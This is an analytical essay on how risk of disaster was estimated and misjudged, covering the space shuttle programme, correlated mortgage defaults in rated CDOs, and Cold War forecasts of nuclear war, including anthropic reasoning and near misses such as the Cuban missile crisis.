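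NASA could have found the problem from its own paperwork. Before Challenger, its list of critical items had 2,369 entries, mostly parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. For the total risk of losing a shuttle to be only 1 in 100,000 per flight, the average entry could have caused a loss no more than once in about 237 million flights. Nobody could have had evidence for a rate that low. But the list didn't include probabilities, so NASA couldn't add them up to check the total.

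### What the safe flights showed

Managers also had 24 safe flights to point to. If the true risk was 1 in 100, a run like that had a 79% chance, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the run was almost certain. The evidence therefore favoured the managers over the engineers by less than 1.3 to 1, which is almost nothing. (The same difficulty arises with the decades that have passed without a nuclear war.)

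The flights provided more information than the bare count, because things kept going slightly wrong. Before a seal failed completely on Challenger, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, though never badly enough to destroy a shuttle. A *near miss* is an incident like this, which could have led to disaster but did not. On one flight the gas ate through a third of a ring's radius. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only when cut three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman thought this misused the term, because the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and the erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint.

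Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Kaplan showing that, even before the accident, the near misses on earlier flights could have pointed to a much higher probability of failure. The managers had this evidence and the failure rate of other rockets, but they set both aside and relied on judgement.

### What the real calculations got right and wrong

After Challenger, NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts draw a *fault tree*, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and an *event tree*, which traces what might happen after one failure.

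In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. The largest single danger was a meteoroid or piece of orbiting junk hitting the shuttle, at 1 in 277, followed by an engine blowing up, at 1 in 652, and debris striking the heat shield during launch, at 1 in 840. They listed common causes separately, and put the risk from a shared fault disabling the electrical power system in orbit at 1 in 5,510, which is eighteen times the managers' earlier estimate of the total risk.

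By then NASA had lost two shuttles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, and Hamlin and colleagues say the estimate agrees well with the record. That agreement is less impressive because the modellers knew about both accidents, used flight data to set some of the failure rates, and were describing a shuttle that NASA had since improved. Older assessments are a fairer test. One from 1995 put the risk between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230, according to Paté-Cornell and Dillon, and Benjamin and colleagues plot one from 1998 at 1 in 234. The final loss rate, about 1 in 68, was slightly above the 1995 range and about three and a half times the 1998 figure, though a single later loss is weak evidence that the 1998 figure was too low.

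The history of the foam suggests why the later figure was low. Analysts studying the heat shield in the early 1990s found that its black tiles accounted for about 10% of the shuttle's total risk, and that insulation falling off the external fuel tank could damage them. Separate NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. In 2001, Paté-Cornell and Dillon gave the foam and the tiles as an example of a dependency that analysts would miss if they divided the shuttle into parts and worked upwards. Two years later, foam from the tank broke a hole in the front edge of Columbia's wing. The foam hit a part of the heat shield next to the tiles rather than the tiles themselves, but the warning closely matched what happened.

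The danger had also changed since the earlier assessments, so even an assessment that was correct when it was made could be wrong by launch. To comply with a directive, NASA had stopped using Freon to apply the foam, and debris strikes rose unexpectedly. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this increased the total risk by about 80%.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate how much even a careful assessment would have missed. They took NASA's model from the end of the programme and removed what had been learned from the two accidents. They conclude that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown. If the real risk was 1 in 10, the assessment would have given about 1 in 50. That is a serious error, but it is far smaller than the managers' error, and a risk of 1 in 50 would still have been clearly unsafe.

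Nuclear reactors show a similar pattern. The first full-scale risk assessment of a reactor predicted one core melt in every 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the study covered American reactors and Chernobyl was Soviet. Still, at Three Mile Island poor instruments misled the operators, and at Chernobyl the operators did things that no analyst had thought to include. In both cases the calculation left out a route to a core melt, and correcting the probabilities of the listed routes would not have added it.

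### Was Challenger's luck about to run out?

NASA also used its later knowledge to recalculate the risk of the early flights. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a newspaper's report that each of the first nine flights had a 1 in 9 chance of disaster and each of the next sixteen, ending with Challenger, had a 1 in 10 chance. If those figures are right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was closer than the managers' but still about ten times too low.

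On these figures, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger was

(8/9)^9 × (9/10)^15 ≈ 0.07,

or about 7%. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, cites the published version of the analysis for a slightly lower risk on the first flight, 1 in 12. Using that for all of the first nine raises the 7% to 9%. Either NASA was fairly lucky for five years or the recalculated risks are too high.

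We can't tell from the flights alone whether the risk was 1 in 100 or closer to the recalculated figures of about 1 in 10. The 24 safe flights favour 1 in 100 by 11 to 1, but the loss of Challenger favours the recalculated figures by 10 to 1, so together they almost cancel out. The evidence for 1 in 10 comes instead from what engineers learned later about the boosters, the foam and the rest of the shuttle. Any mistakes they made in judging how often those faults would have been fatal would also make that estimate less accurate.

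The recalculation is more informative about how the risk changed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 flights and dropped sharply only after the accidents had made the main dangers obvious. Engineers often expect a new machine to get steadily safer as they gain experience with it, but every early flight used the same flawed booster joint and the same kind of foam, and a successful flight didn't fix either one.

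### Mortgages that default together

In the mortgage case, the analysts' method of combining probabilities was itself flawed. A mortgage security pays investors from many homeowners' monthly payments. A *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO, pools such securities or other debts and divides the income into slices. Losses fall on the bottom slice first, so investors in the top slice lose money only if a great many homeowners stop paying. Rating agencies rated many of these top slices AAA, their highest grade.

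Nate Silver tells the story in *The Signal and the Noise*, his 2012 book about prediction, which came out three years before the six stages. The rating agency Standard & Poor's estimated that an AAA-rated CDO had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, or about 1 in 850. Around 28% of them defaulted, more than 230 times the estimated rate.

Silver explains the mechanism with an investment that loses money only if all five of its mortgages default. Each mortgage has a 5% chance of default. If the mortgages are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.05^5, or 1 in 3.2 million. If either all of them default or none does, it is 1 in 20. The risk is then 160,000 times greater even though each mortgage is as safe as before, so an analyst could check all five and find nothing wrong with the inputs.

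Real mortgages lie somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 90% chance that house prices hold up and each homeowner has a 2% chance of defaulting, and a 10% chance that prices slump and each has a 32% chance. The average chance of default is still 5%. But the chance that all five default is now about 0.1 × 0.32^5, or 1 in 3,000, since the case where prices hold up adds a negligible amount. That is about a thousand times the chance if defaults were independent, even though most people would consider this much dependence ordinary. Doubling each mortgage's chance of default to 10%, while keeping them independent, would have made the risk only 32 times as high.

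The bottom slice, by contrast, is safer when the mortgages default together. An investor who loses money if any of the five defaults faces a 23% risk if the defaults are independent and a 5% risk if all five always default together. A common cause therefore doesn't make the whole pool riskier on average, but it moves risk from the slices everyone knew were risky to the ones cautious investors had bought because they looked safe.

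The agencies assumed that mortgages were much more independent than they turned out to be, though not completely independent. They also underestimated how many people would default. The two errors are hard to separate because falling house prices both raised the number of defaults and made them happen together. But the slice was designed to survive moderate errors in the inputs, so such an error could hardly have produced a 230-fold gap unless dependence between mortgages had amplified it.

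Thousands of defaults in one housing crash share a cause, so they are not thousands of separate tests, and the agency might just have been unlucky. Suppose AAA-rated CDOs never default in normal times and 28% of them default in a crash. For the five-year default rate to average 0.12%, a crash could come in only 0.43% of five-year periods, or about once in 1,200 years. But the United States had last seen mass mortgage defaults in the 1930s.

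Ord and colleagues' correction for the possibility that an argument is flawed applies directly to Silver's five mortgages. An analyst could put the risk of losing all five at 1 in 3.2 million only by having no doubt that they were independent. An analyst who was 99% sure of this, and thought there was a 1% chance that they would all default together or not at all, should have put the risk at about 1 in 2,000.

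## Who forecast nuclear war during the Cold War, and on what reasoning?

Forecasters of nuclear war had no data comparable to flight records or loan histories, so they had to rely mostly on argument. Several of the best-known forecasts now circulate in lists that sceptics compiled to show how wrong the forecasters were. Mueller (2018), a political scientist who thinks people have exaggerated the nuclear danger since the 1940s, gives one such list in *Foreign Affairs*. The original statements were often more careful than these lists suggest, and some forecasters attached conditions that later writers dropped.

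### Russell's three possibilities

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made perhaps the most famous forecast in his essay "The Future of Mankind". The essay appeared in his book *Unpopular Essays* in 1950, which is the date UnHerd (2021), an online magazine, gives for it. Mueller dates it to 1951, probably because an American magazine printed it that year.

Bertrand Russell wrote that by the end of the twentieth century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have happened: human life would have ended, the world's population would have fallen catastrophically and the survivors reverted to barbarism, or a single government would control all the major weapons of war.

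Russell listed three possible outcomes and claimed there were no others. A many-route estimate would instead list different ways of reaching a single disaster. Two of his outcomes were catastrophes, and the only safe one was world government. A reader who accepts this list and gives world government a 20% chance must give catastrophe the remaining 80%, without having considered how a war would start.

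None of Russell's three outcomes happened. The United States and the Soviet Union remained armed rivals for four decades without fighting a major war against each other, and after the Soviet Union collapsed the world still had many governments and several nuclear powers. Russell could leave out the possibility that the situation of 1950 would continue only if he thought it couldn't last 50 years. To be 95% sure of that, he would have had to give each year about a 6% chance of ending the rivalry, through either a catastrophe or a world government. The forecast depends much more on that rate than on how destructive nuclear weapons are.

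The words "quite unforeseeable" technically keep Russell's forecast from being false, but UnHerd reasonably asks whether nobody could have foreseen that people would muddle through. The historian Arnold Toynbee had forecast something very close to that in December 1949. Russell could have fixed his list by adding a fourth possibility, but then he would have lost his argument that only world government could prevent disaster.

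Russell had made a looser version of the argument in August 1945, in an essay he was writing when he learned of the bombing of Nagasaki. He wrote that humanity would either perish or acquire "some slight degree of common sense". That forecast could hardly be proved wrong, since any survivor could say that governments had shown a little common sense. He later said that only world government could save humanity, a forecast that could be proved wrong. The writer Jonathan Schell made a similar one in 1982. According to Mueller, Schell expected people either to destroy themselves or to rid the earth of nuclear weapons, and they have done neither.

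In February 1958, Russell gave the human race an even chance of still existing in 40 years, according to an Associated Press report reprinted in the International Socialist Review (1958). The "even chance" is the reporter's paraphrase, but the forecast has a deadline, 1998, and it refers to extinction, which is worse than war. Spread evenly over the period, the risk is about 1.7% a year. Russell was speaking at a rally, where he said that humanity could survive only if every country banned the hydrogen bomb. No such ban followed, so he couldn't have defended the forecast by saying that people had taken his advice.

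Russell gave his estimate of an even chance at a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rally, and he certainly wanted to persuade his audience. McMaster University's *Man's Peril* quotes his explanation of an earlier BBC broadcast, that he had to find "some way of making the world understand" the danger. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) wrote, this time without a number, that the human race "may soon be dying", and he included a chapter on why people dislike world government. He may well have believed the even chance, but a campaigner has reasons to choose a frightening round number.

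### Lists of ways a war could start

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, complained in 1960 that even some experts talked as if the only choices were surrender, preventive war or eventual annihilation. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of extracts from Kahn's books, also includes his list of ways a nuclear war could begin: by accident, through miscalculation, by a deliberate first strike, or because a third country drew the superpowers in.

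Kahn did not combine these routes into a total probability. In 1962 he offered an "undocumented estimate" that the world's equilibrium would last "a small number of decades", and in 1965 he wrote that no one really knew the probability of things going wrong. He expected nuclear weapons to spread to governments that were neither cautious nor prosperous, which would have made every route on his list more likely. By 1965 he could imagine fifty or sixty countries acquiring nuclear weapons within a year or two in the 1980s or 1990s.

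Mueller quotes Kahn as thinking it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. Kahn usually made his forecasts conditional, in this case on the arms race being uncontrolled. According to Wohlstetter, Kahn feared a "cataclysm" by 2000, or even by 1965, unless people thought more clearly about nuclear weapons. Kahn (1960) wrote in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* that the world needed arms control to reach 1975 "without a major catastrophe". The superpowers then agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963 and missiles in 1972, but they kept building warheads. People can disagree about whether that was a controlled arms race, so these forecasts are very hard to score.

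The most confident forecast on Mueller's list came from C. P. Snow, a British novelist and scientist. In 1960 he told American scientists it was a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. His forecast was also conditional, since it assumed the nuclear powers would reach no agreement to restrain the arms race. Without one, he argued, more countries would get the bomb, and with so many weapons in so many hands, accident, folly or madness would set some of them off.

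Snow's forecast is a pure case of many-route reasoning, because he saw so many chances of an explosion that he treated the total probability as 100%. By the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had exploded except in tests. The partial test ban of 1963 gives him some excuse, but probably not much, because the arms race continued and China joined it in 1964. Kahn seems to have had Snow in mind when he criticised people who set a mere risk against "the certainty of disaster".

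President Jimmy Carter also listed several routes to nuclear war. In his farewell address, he said it "may only be" a matter of time before madness, desperation, greed or miscalculation let one loose. Humphry (1982) misquotes this as a prediction that it was "now only a matter of time".

Snow and Kahn both expected nuclear weapons to spread much faster than they did. So did John F. Kennedy, who said during his 1960 campaign that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capability by the next election, in 1964. Five countries had tested a weapon by then, and about eight had nuclear weapons at the end of the century. Because Snow and Kahn shared this mistaken assumption, their forecasts are only partly independent failures of many-route reasoning.

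The routes to war that they described also affected one another, which multiplying or adding probabilities does not capture. Hudson Institute's *Some Problems in the Near Future*, an analysis of the spread of nuclear weapons, observes that every small war or accident would create pressure to reform the system. If so, a minor disaster on one route makes the others safer. The Cuban missile crisis had this effect when it led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline. A forecaster who adds up decades of accident risk at today's rate will miss such improvements.

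American officials worried most about a deliberate attack. The Wilson Quarterly's *The rewards of being wrong about nuclear war* (2013) describes their search for the "moment of maximum danger", when the Soviet Union would be strong enough to strike by surprise. After the Korean War began in 1950, the head of the Air Force, Hoyt Vandenberg, put that moment only eight months away. According to a historical study summarised in the article, such forecasts helped to keep the peace, partly because officials who simulated a war over Berlin learned that they would not be willing to fight one. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to get a war started." But the Soviet archives later showed that the Soviet Union had never had plans for a surprise attack on the United States, so Vandenberg's fear can't have been a *self-defeating forecast* in any simple sense.

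### The RAND panel

The best-documented numerical forecasts come from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a trial of the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Six panels, each on a different subject, answered four rounds of questionnaires about two months apart. On average, 14 or 15 people on each panel replied in each round.

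The median member of the panel on war gave a 10% chance of another major war within 10 years and a 25% chance within 25 years. The deadlines were therefore 1974 and 1989. The panel also judged how such a war would be most likely to begin:

| Route | Share of the risk |
|---|---|
| Escalation of a political crisis | 45% |
| Escalation of a minor war already under way | 37% |
| Inadvertence | 11% |
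| Surprise attack outside a crisis | 7% |

This resembles Kahn's list, but the panel estimated the 10% and 25% chances of war directly instead of combining the routes. Gordon and Helmer asked separately how a war would start if there was one. The routes' shares had to add up to 100%, so adding another route could not raise the total chance of war. Multiplying the two answers gives about an 11% chance of a war by crisis escalation within 25 years, and less than 2% for a surprise attack of the kind that worried Vandenberg.

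The experts revised their estimates as events unfolded. Between June 1963 and January 1964, a period that included the partial test ban, no member who answered both times raised the ten-year estimate, and the median member cut it by a fifth. The panel's median for the next ten years would fall by 75%, to 2.5%, if governments vigorously pursued the measures each member favoured. The typical member expected a reduction of only 25% in their own estimate, so the fall in the panel's median overstates how optimistic individual members were.

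Nobody lists this panel among the forecasters who were wrong, and rightly so, because experts who put the chance of war at 25% thought peace was three times as likely.

### Small risks that add up

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer known for his work on cryptography, made the most mathematical forecast. In the mid-1980s he was on leave to volunteer full-time for Beyond War, a peace campaign. In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), he called a third world war "a mathematical certainty" on the path the world was then following.

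Hellman's proof treats the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. Before 1945 the world could move back and forth between them. Hellman assumes that civilisation could not recover from a nuclear war, so the world can now enter global war but never leave it. Because the risk accumulates each year, he concludes that war must eventually come, just as anyone who keeps playing Russian roulette is eventually shot.

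The proof doesn't show when nuclear war would happen. If the chance of war is 1% a year, the average wait is a century, and if it is one in a million a year, the average wait is a million years, so decades of peace are consistent with the proof.

Hellman also mistakenly writes that it makes no difference if the probability varies over time, as long as it stays above zero. War is not certain if the probability falls quickly enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance that a war will ever happen is only about 14%.

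Hellman's own solution was to add a third state, a "world beyond war", which, like war, the world would never leave. The outcome then depends on which of the two comes first. If each year has a 1% chance of war and a 3% chance of reaching the safe state, war comes first only a quarter of the time. This is a much better argument for peace campaigning than the claim of inevitability, because it shows how much even a modest chance of reform lowers the risk of war. Unlike Russell, Hellman also included continued rivalry, but only as a temporary state.

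Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, makes the case more carefully. He thinks the yearly risk is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and concedes that if the risk is low enough, people may solve the problem before a war breaks out. He argues that deterrence can last only if every part of it works without failing for the rest of history. Put this way, the argument is a stepwise estimate of survival in which each year adds a step.

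Converting the forecasts with deadlines into constant yearly risks shows how much they differed. The table treats near-certainty as 95%.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Period | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, 1960: nuclear weapons go off | near-certain | 10 years | 26% |
| Russell, 1950: catastrophe or world government | near-certain | 50 years | 6% |
| Russell, 1958: human extinction | 50% | 40 years | 1.7% |
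| RAND panel, 1964: major war | 25% | 25 years | 1.1% |
| RAND panel, 1964: major war | 10% | 10 years | 1.0% |

The rows cover different events, so they aren't strictly comparable. But Snow's yearly figure is more than twenty times the panel's, even though Snow and the panel both took the danger seriously.

### Morgenthau and the opinion polls

Mueller writes that in 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the modern study of international relations, "proclaimed" the world to be moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Morgenthau gave hardly any reasoning. But he said this privately to a former student, Francis Boyle, who had asked him about the future at the end of a visit to his home. Boyle recalls in *2011 Prospects for Humanity* that Morgenthau was in poor health and died the following summer.

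The only reason he gave was that the international system was "too unstable to survive for long". He named no date, though he feared that Boyle might live to see the war. In an earlier essay, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2018), he argued more carefully that people should not assume a nuclear war can't happen just because it would be absurd. That is a good reason to think a war is possible, but it doesn't show that one is coming.

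Russell, Snow, Schell and Hellman were all trying to get people to act, and they had reason to stress what would happen if nobody did. Morgenthau thought nothing would help, so his remark is probably better evidence of what he expected. It is also one of the hardest to test, because it had no deadline. Albert Einstein's 1946 warning that the world was drifting towards "unparalleled catastrophe" had no deadline either, though Hellman treated it as a prophecy.

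Much of the public was also pessimistic. In 1946 and 1947, between 60% and 75% of Americans told pollsters they expected the United States to fight in another world war within 25 years. Only about half as many predicted a war when pollsters offered a "fairly good chance to avoid it" as an alternative answer.

Rendall reports that in the 1980s large minorities of Americans, and smaller but substantial numbers of Western Europeans, thought a nuclear war likely within ten years. In one group of University of New Hampshire students, 44% put the chance of a nuclear war before 2000 at 50% or more. The psychologist Susan Fiske multiplied Americans' estimates of the chance of war by their estimates of the chance that they would die in it, and concluded that they put their chance of dying in a nuclear attack at about one in three.

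Few people probably believed this in the way they believed a weather forecast. When researchers asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future. Some respondents may also have said 50% because they had no idea how likely it was. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans still put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack in their lifetimes at close to 50%.

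### Forecasts of peace

Toynbee's forecast appeared in American newspapers on 28 December 1949, four months after the first Soviet nuclear test. Paleo-Future's *No Shooting War Before Year 2000 (1949)* (2008) reproduces the report, which says he predicted that the cold war with Russia would not become a shooting war before 2000. His quoted words are weaker than this summary. He said that a shooting war was "not inevitable within the next 50 years", but added that he would be "extremely surprised" if either side started one.

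He reasoned that a cold war served both sides' aims better than a shooting war, and he noted that the Berlin crisis had just ended without fighting. He also expected the struggle to move to Asia, as it soon did in Korea and later in Vietnam. Soviet forces took part in the Korean War within a year, so a strict judge could say he was wrong almost immediately. But he was right if "shooting war" means a general war between the two powers, which is the natural reading. He was wrong to expect the cold war to last another fifty years.

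Winston Churchill suggested in 1955 that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror", meaning that fear of nuclear weapons might prevent their use. He hedged this with "it may well be" and set no deadline. Mueller accepts that peace lasted but thinks Churchill was wrong about why. He argues that the Soviet Union never wanted to invade Western Europe and that the memory of the Second World War was enough to deter everyone.

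Toynbee and Churchill each made a single judgement about what governments wanted or feared, rather than listing the steps to a war and multiplying their probabilities. Their success is therefore little evidence about stepwise estimates. Similar judgements have also failed. In December 1938, according to figures that Kahn collected, Lloyd's of London offered odds of 32 to 1 against a war in 1939, which imply a chance of about 3%. On 7 August 1939, ten of twelve European reporters still predicted no war that year, but Germany invaded Poland on 1 September.

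## Does the absence of nuclear war show that the forecasts were wrong?

Mueller thinks it does. None of the predicted disasters has happened, he writes, so "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." But Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) puts the chance of a nuclear war during the Cold War above 50%. Rendall and Hellman also think that the danger was substantial and that the world was partly lucky.

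Mueller's argument is about motives, mainly that Soviet leaders did not want another world war. Western strategists saw that the Soviet Union was able to attack and wrongly concluded that it was eager to. According to History News Network, the lawyer Theodore Voorhees similarly argues that John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev were posturing and that neither intended to start a nuclear war. In October 1961, about sixty American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie in Berlin, but the two leaders ended the confrontation within hours and without violence.

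But a war can start without either leader wanting one. Hellman points out that every tank commander at Checkpoint Charlie could have opened fire, with or without permission. Mueller grants that disasters were possible but says little about accidents, which is the biggest gap in his case. He also quotes the historian Vojtech Mastny's finding that the war scenarios of the Soviet Union and its allies all assumed that NATO would attack first. That suggests they weren't planning an invasion, but a government that expects an attack is also more likely to believe a false alarm.

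Rendall thinks skill and luck are compatible explanations. Passengers owe a safe landing mostly to the pilot and the engineers, yet planes still crash now and then. He adds that wars between great powers have averaged about two a century, so their absence since 1945 could be due to chance. At that rate, the probability of going 81 years without such a war is about 20%.

Rendall's case is weakest on the size of the risk, which he puts closer to one in a hundred a year than to one in a million. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between those is one in 10,000. At that rate the total risk since 1949 would be less than 1%, so someone could accept Rendall's statement and still agree with Mueller.

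### What 77 years of peace can show

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and from then on two hostile powers had nuclear weapons. Suppose the risk of nuclear war since then has been 0.1%, 1% or 3% a year, and that all three seemed equally likely at the start. The updated probability of each is its starting probability multiplied by the chance of no nuclear war over the whole period at that level of risk, rescaled so that the three add up to 100%.

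| Yearly risk | Chance of peace, 1949 to 2026 | Probability at the start | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 33% | 62% |
| 1% | 46% | 33% | 31% |
| 3% | 10% | 33% | 6% |

The absence of nuclear war nearly doubles the probability of the lowest-risk hypothesis and cuts the probability of the highest-risk one to a fifth of its earlier value, while the probability of the 1% hypothesis hardly changes. The average estimate of yearly risk falls from about 1.4% to about 0.6%, which still means roughly a 5% chance of nuclear war in the next ten years.

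Mueller's choice between extraordinary luck and exaggerated risk therefore leaves out the most interesting cases. If the risk was 1% a year, the world had about a one-in-two chance of avoiding nuclear war so far. If it was 3%, the chance was about one in ten, so the outcome was lucky but not extraordinary. It would take about 300 years without nuclear war to count against the 1% estimate as strongly as an event counts against a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance.

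The answer also depends on how likely a reader thought each figure was to begin with. Someone who was 90% sure of the 1% figure in 1949, and split the rest evenly between the other two, would still be 89% sure of it today. The absence of nuclear war does little to distinguish a risk of 0.1% a year from one in a million, because under either risk war was very unlikely.

The old forecasts fare very differently under this test. C. P. Snow was certain of a nuclear explosion within ten years, which gave the actual outcome no chance, so his forecast was wrong unless the partial test ban excuses him. The RAND panel gave a 25% chance of a major war by 1989, and therefore a 75% chance of the actual outcome. A forecast of certain peace would have given that outcome 100%, so the evidence favors it over the panel's forecast by only 4 to 3.

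All this assumes that the risk was the same every year. If most of the risk came in a few crises, the quiet years are weak evidence of how the next crisis would go.

### Outcomes that leave no observers

In 1958 Bertrand Russell gave the human race an even chance of surviving for 40 years. If it had gone extinct, nobody would have been left to find that he was right to worry. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave no observers.

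*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) applies this argument to nuclear war and concludes that the risk is higher than the absence of nuclear war so far suggests.

How much higher depends on whether a war would leave survivors. If it would certainly kill everyone, anyone who looks back will find peace whatever the risk was. On this view the peace is no evidence, and the three hypotheses in the table should each keep a probability of one third. But if nine nuclear wars in ten would leave people able to look back, those people would usually find a war in their past if there had been one. The same correction then gives 61%, 32% and 7%, almost exactly the figures in the table. *Against Anthropic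 Shadow*, an essay critical of the whole idea, also notes that the supposed bias grows as survival becomes less likely. Most nuclear wars that forecasters had in mind would have killed an enormous number of people but not everyone, so the correction is small.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) thinks that no correction is needed even for extinction. He examines an example from Ćirković and colleagues in which each period has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. People who survive a long series of periods will typically find eruptions in only 1 period in 11. The true rate is 5.5 times higher, so it seems that survivors should multiply the rate they observe by 5.5.

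That would be a mistake, because survivors have to infer the true rate. If eruptions were that common, humanity would have only about a 0.25% chance of lasting ten periods, so its long survival is strong evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that this evidence cancels the reason for raising the estimate, so over a long record the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate. He compares the mistake to ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a medical test.

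Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth's history. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead. Since she finds them alive, she reasonably concludes that the risk was low. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts, except that he knows he is Jack and not Jill. Thomas sees no reason why this difference should change Jack's estimate.

This seems right, although Thomas admits that one step is controversial. Philosophers disagree about whether being alive is evidence about how many people there are, and some answers would change how Jill should reason. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival to 1998 favors a forecast of certain survival over Russell's forecast of extinction by 2 to 1, but if he is wrong, it may not count against Russell's forecast at all. For a war with survivors, both views lead to nearly the same answer.

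### The odds in October 1962

The absence of nuclear war alone isn't enough to tell whether the yearly risk was 0.1% or 1%, so both sides look at how close the world came to nuclear war. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy imposed a naval blockade, and Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a private commitment to remove American missiles from Turkey.

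*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) collects how Americans involved in the crisis judged its danger. Kennedy put the chance of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even," according to his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said one in 100. Douglas Dillon, another Kennedy adviser during the crisis, saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange, while the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, feared that he might not live out the week.

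These figures are overall impressions that nobody seems to have built from steps or routes. The peaceful outcome favours Bundy's figure over the middle of Kennedy's range by only about 1.7 to 1, though the two differ by a factor of forty. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, allows that Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, but finds it sobering that a leader would begin such a confrontation while believing the odds were that bad. That is a problem for Mueller too, because although Kennedy didn't want a nuclear war, he was willing to run what he thought was at least a one-in-three risk of war, if Sorensen quoted him correctly.

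Hellman points out that no American knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion, and his staff prepared a version of his televised speech announcing that the strikes had taken place. Hellman concludes that humanity would have little chance of surviving ten crises like this one, so he puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war in each at more than 10%.

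Hellman then estimates what the yearly risk of a major nuclear war was before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, by ruling out higher and lower figures. At 10% a year, the world should have had about six such wars in sixty years, and the chance of having none would have been 1 in 400. At 0.1% a year, deterrence would last about 1,000 years on average. Hellman expects 10 to 20 crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time and thinks it imprudent to count on surviving them all. That leaves about 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%.

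Hellman has good reason to rule out an annual risk of 10%, but his case against the low figure is much weaker. One crisis every sixty years, with a 10% risk in each, comes to about 0.17% a year, which is below the bottom of his own range. For major crises alone to produce a 1% annual risk, each would need a 60% chance of ending in nuclear war, which is higher than Kennedy's odds. Hellman does say "greater than 10%" for each crisis, and false alarms and smaller crises add to the total, so 1% a year could still be right, but his argument doesn't establish it.

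In *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2020), Sherwin lists several reasons why the crisis ended peacefully. Neither leader wanted war, Fidel Castro frightened Khrushchev into thinking that an American attack was imminent, the ambassador Adlai Stevenson persuaded Kennedy that diplomacy could work, and Kennedy rejected his generals' advice to attack. Sherwin also credits luck. After he retired, McNamara said that Khrushchev and Kennedy were "lucky as well as wise", a remark quoted by the astronomer Martin Rees in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012).

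If peace needed everything on Sherwin's list, many things had to go right and it could easily have failed. If any one item would have been enough, there were several independent ways to keep the peace, so the danger was much smaller. Historians can describe each item in great detail without learning which is true, because the crisis happened only once.

### Two near misses

Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to the toss of a coin that has always landed tails, meaning no war. He suggests also watching how the coin lands, because tails is less reassuring if the coin first teetered on its edge, meaning war came close. But people disagree about when war came close.

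On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. According to one crew member, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that a world war might have begun and gave orders to arm the nuclear torpedo. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Baum and colleagues also cite a different account, in which Arkhipov helped calm Savitsky but the submarine was never close to firing.

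Hellman thinks that, if the first account is correct, it is reasonable to put the chance that the crew would use the torpedo at about 25%, because one of the two officers wanted to use it. An optimist could reply that a second officer is there to stop a frightened captain, and that this one did.

The other incident took place on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the bunker, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), he did so because five missiles were far fewer than Soviet doctrine expected in a first strike, and because the system could not confirm them by detecting their trails. Investigators later found that sunlight had set off the satellite's sensors.

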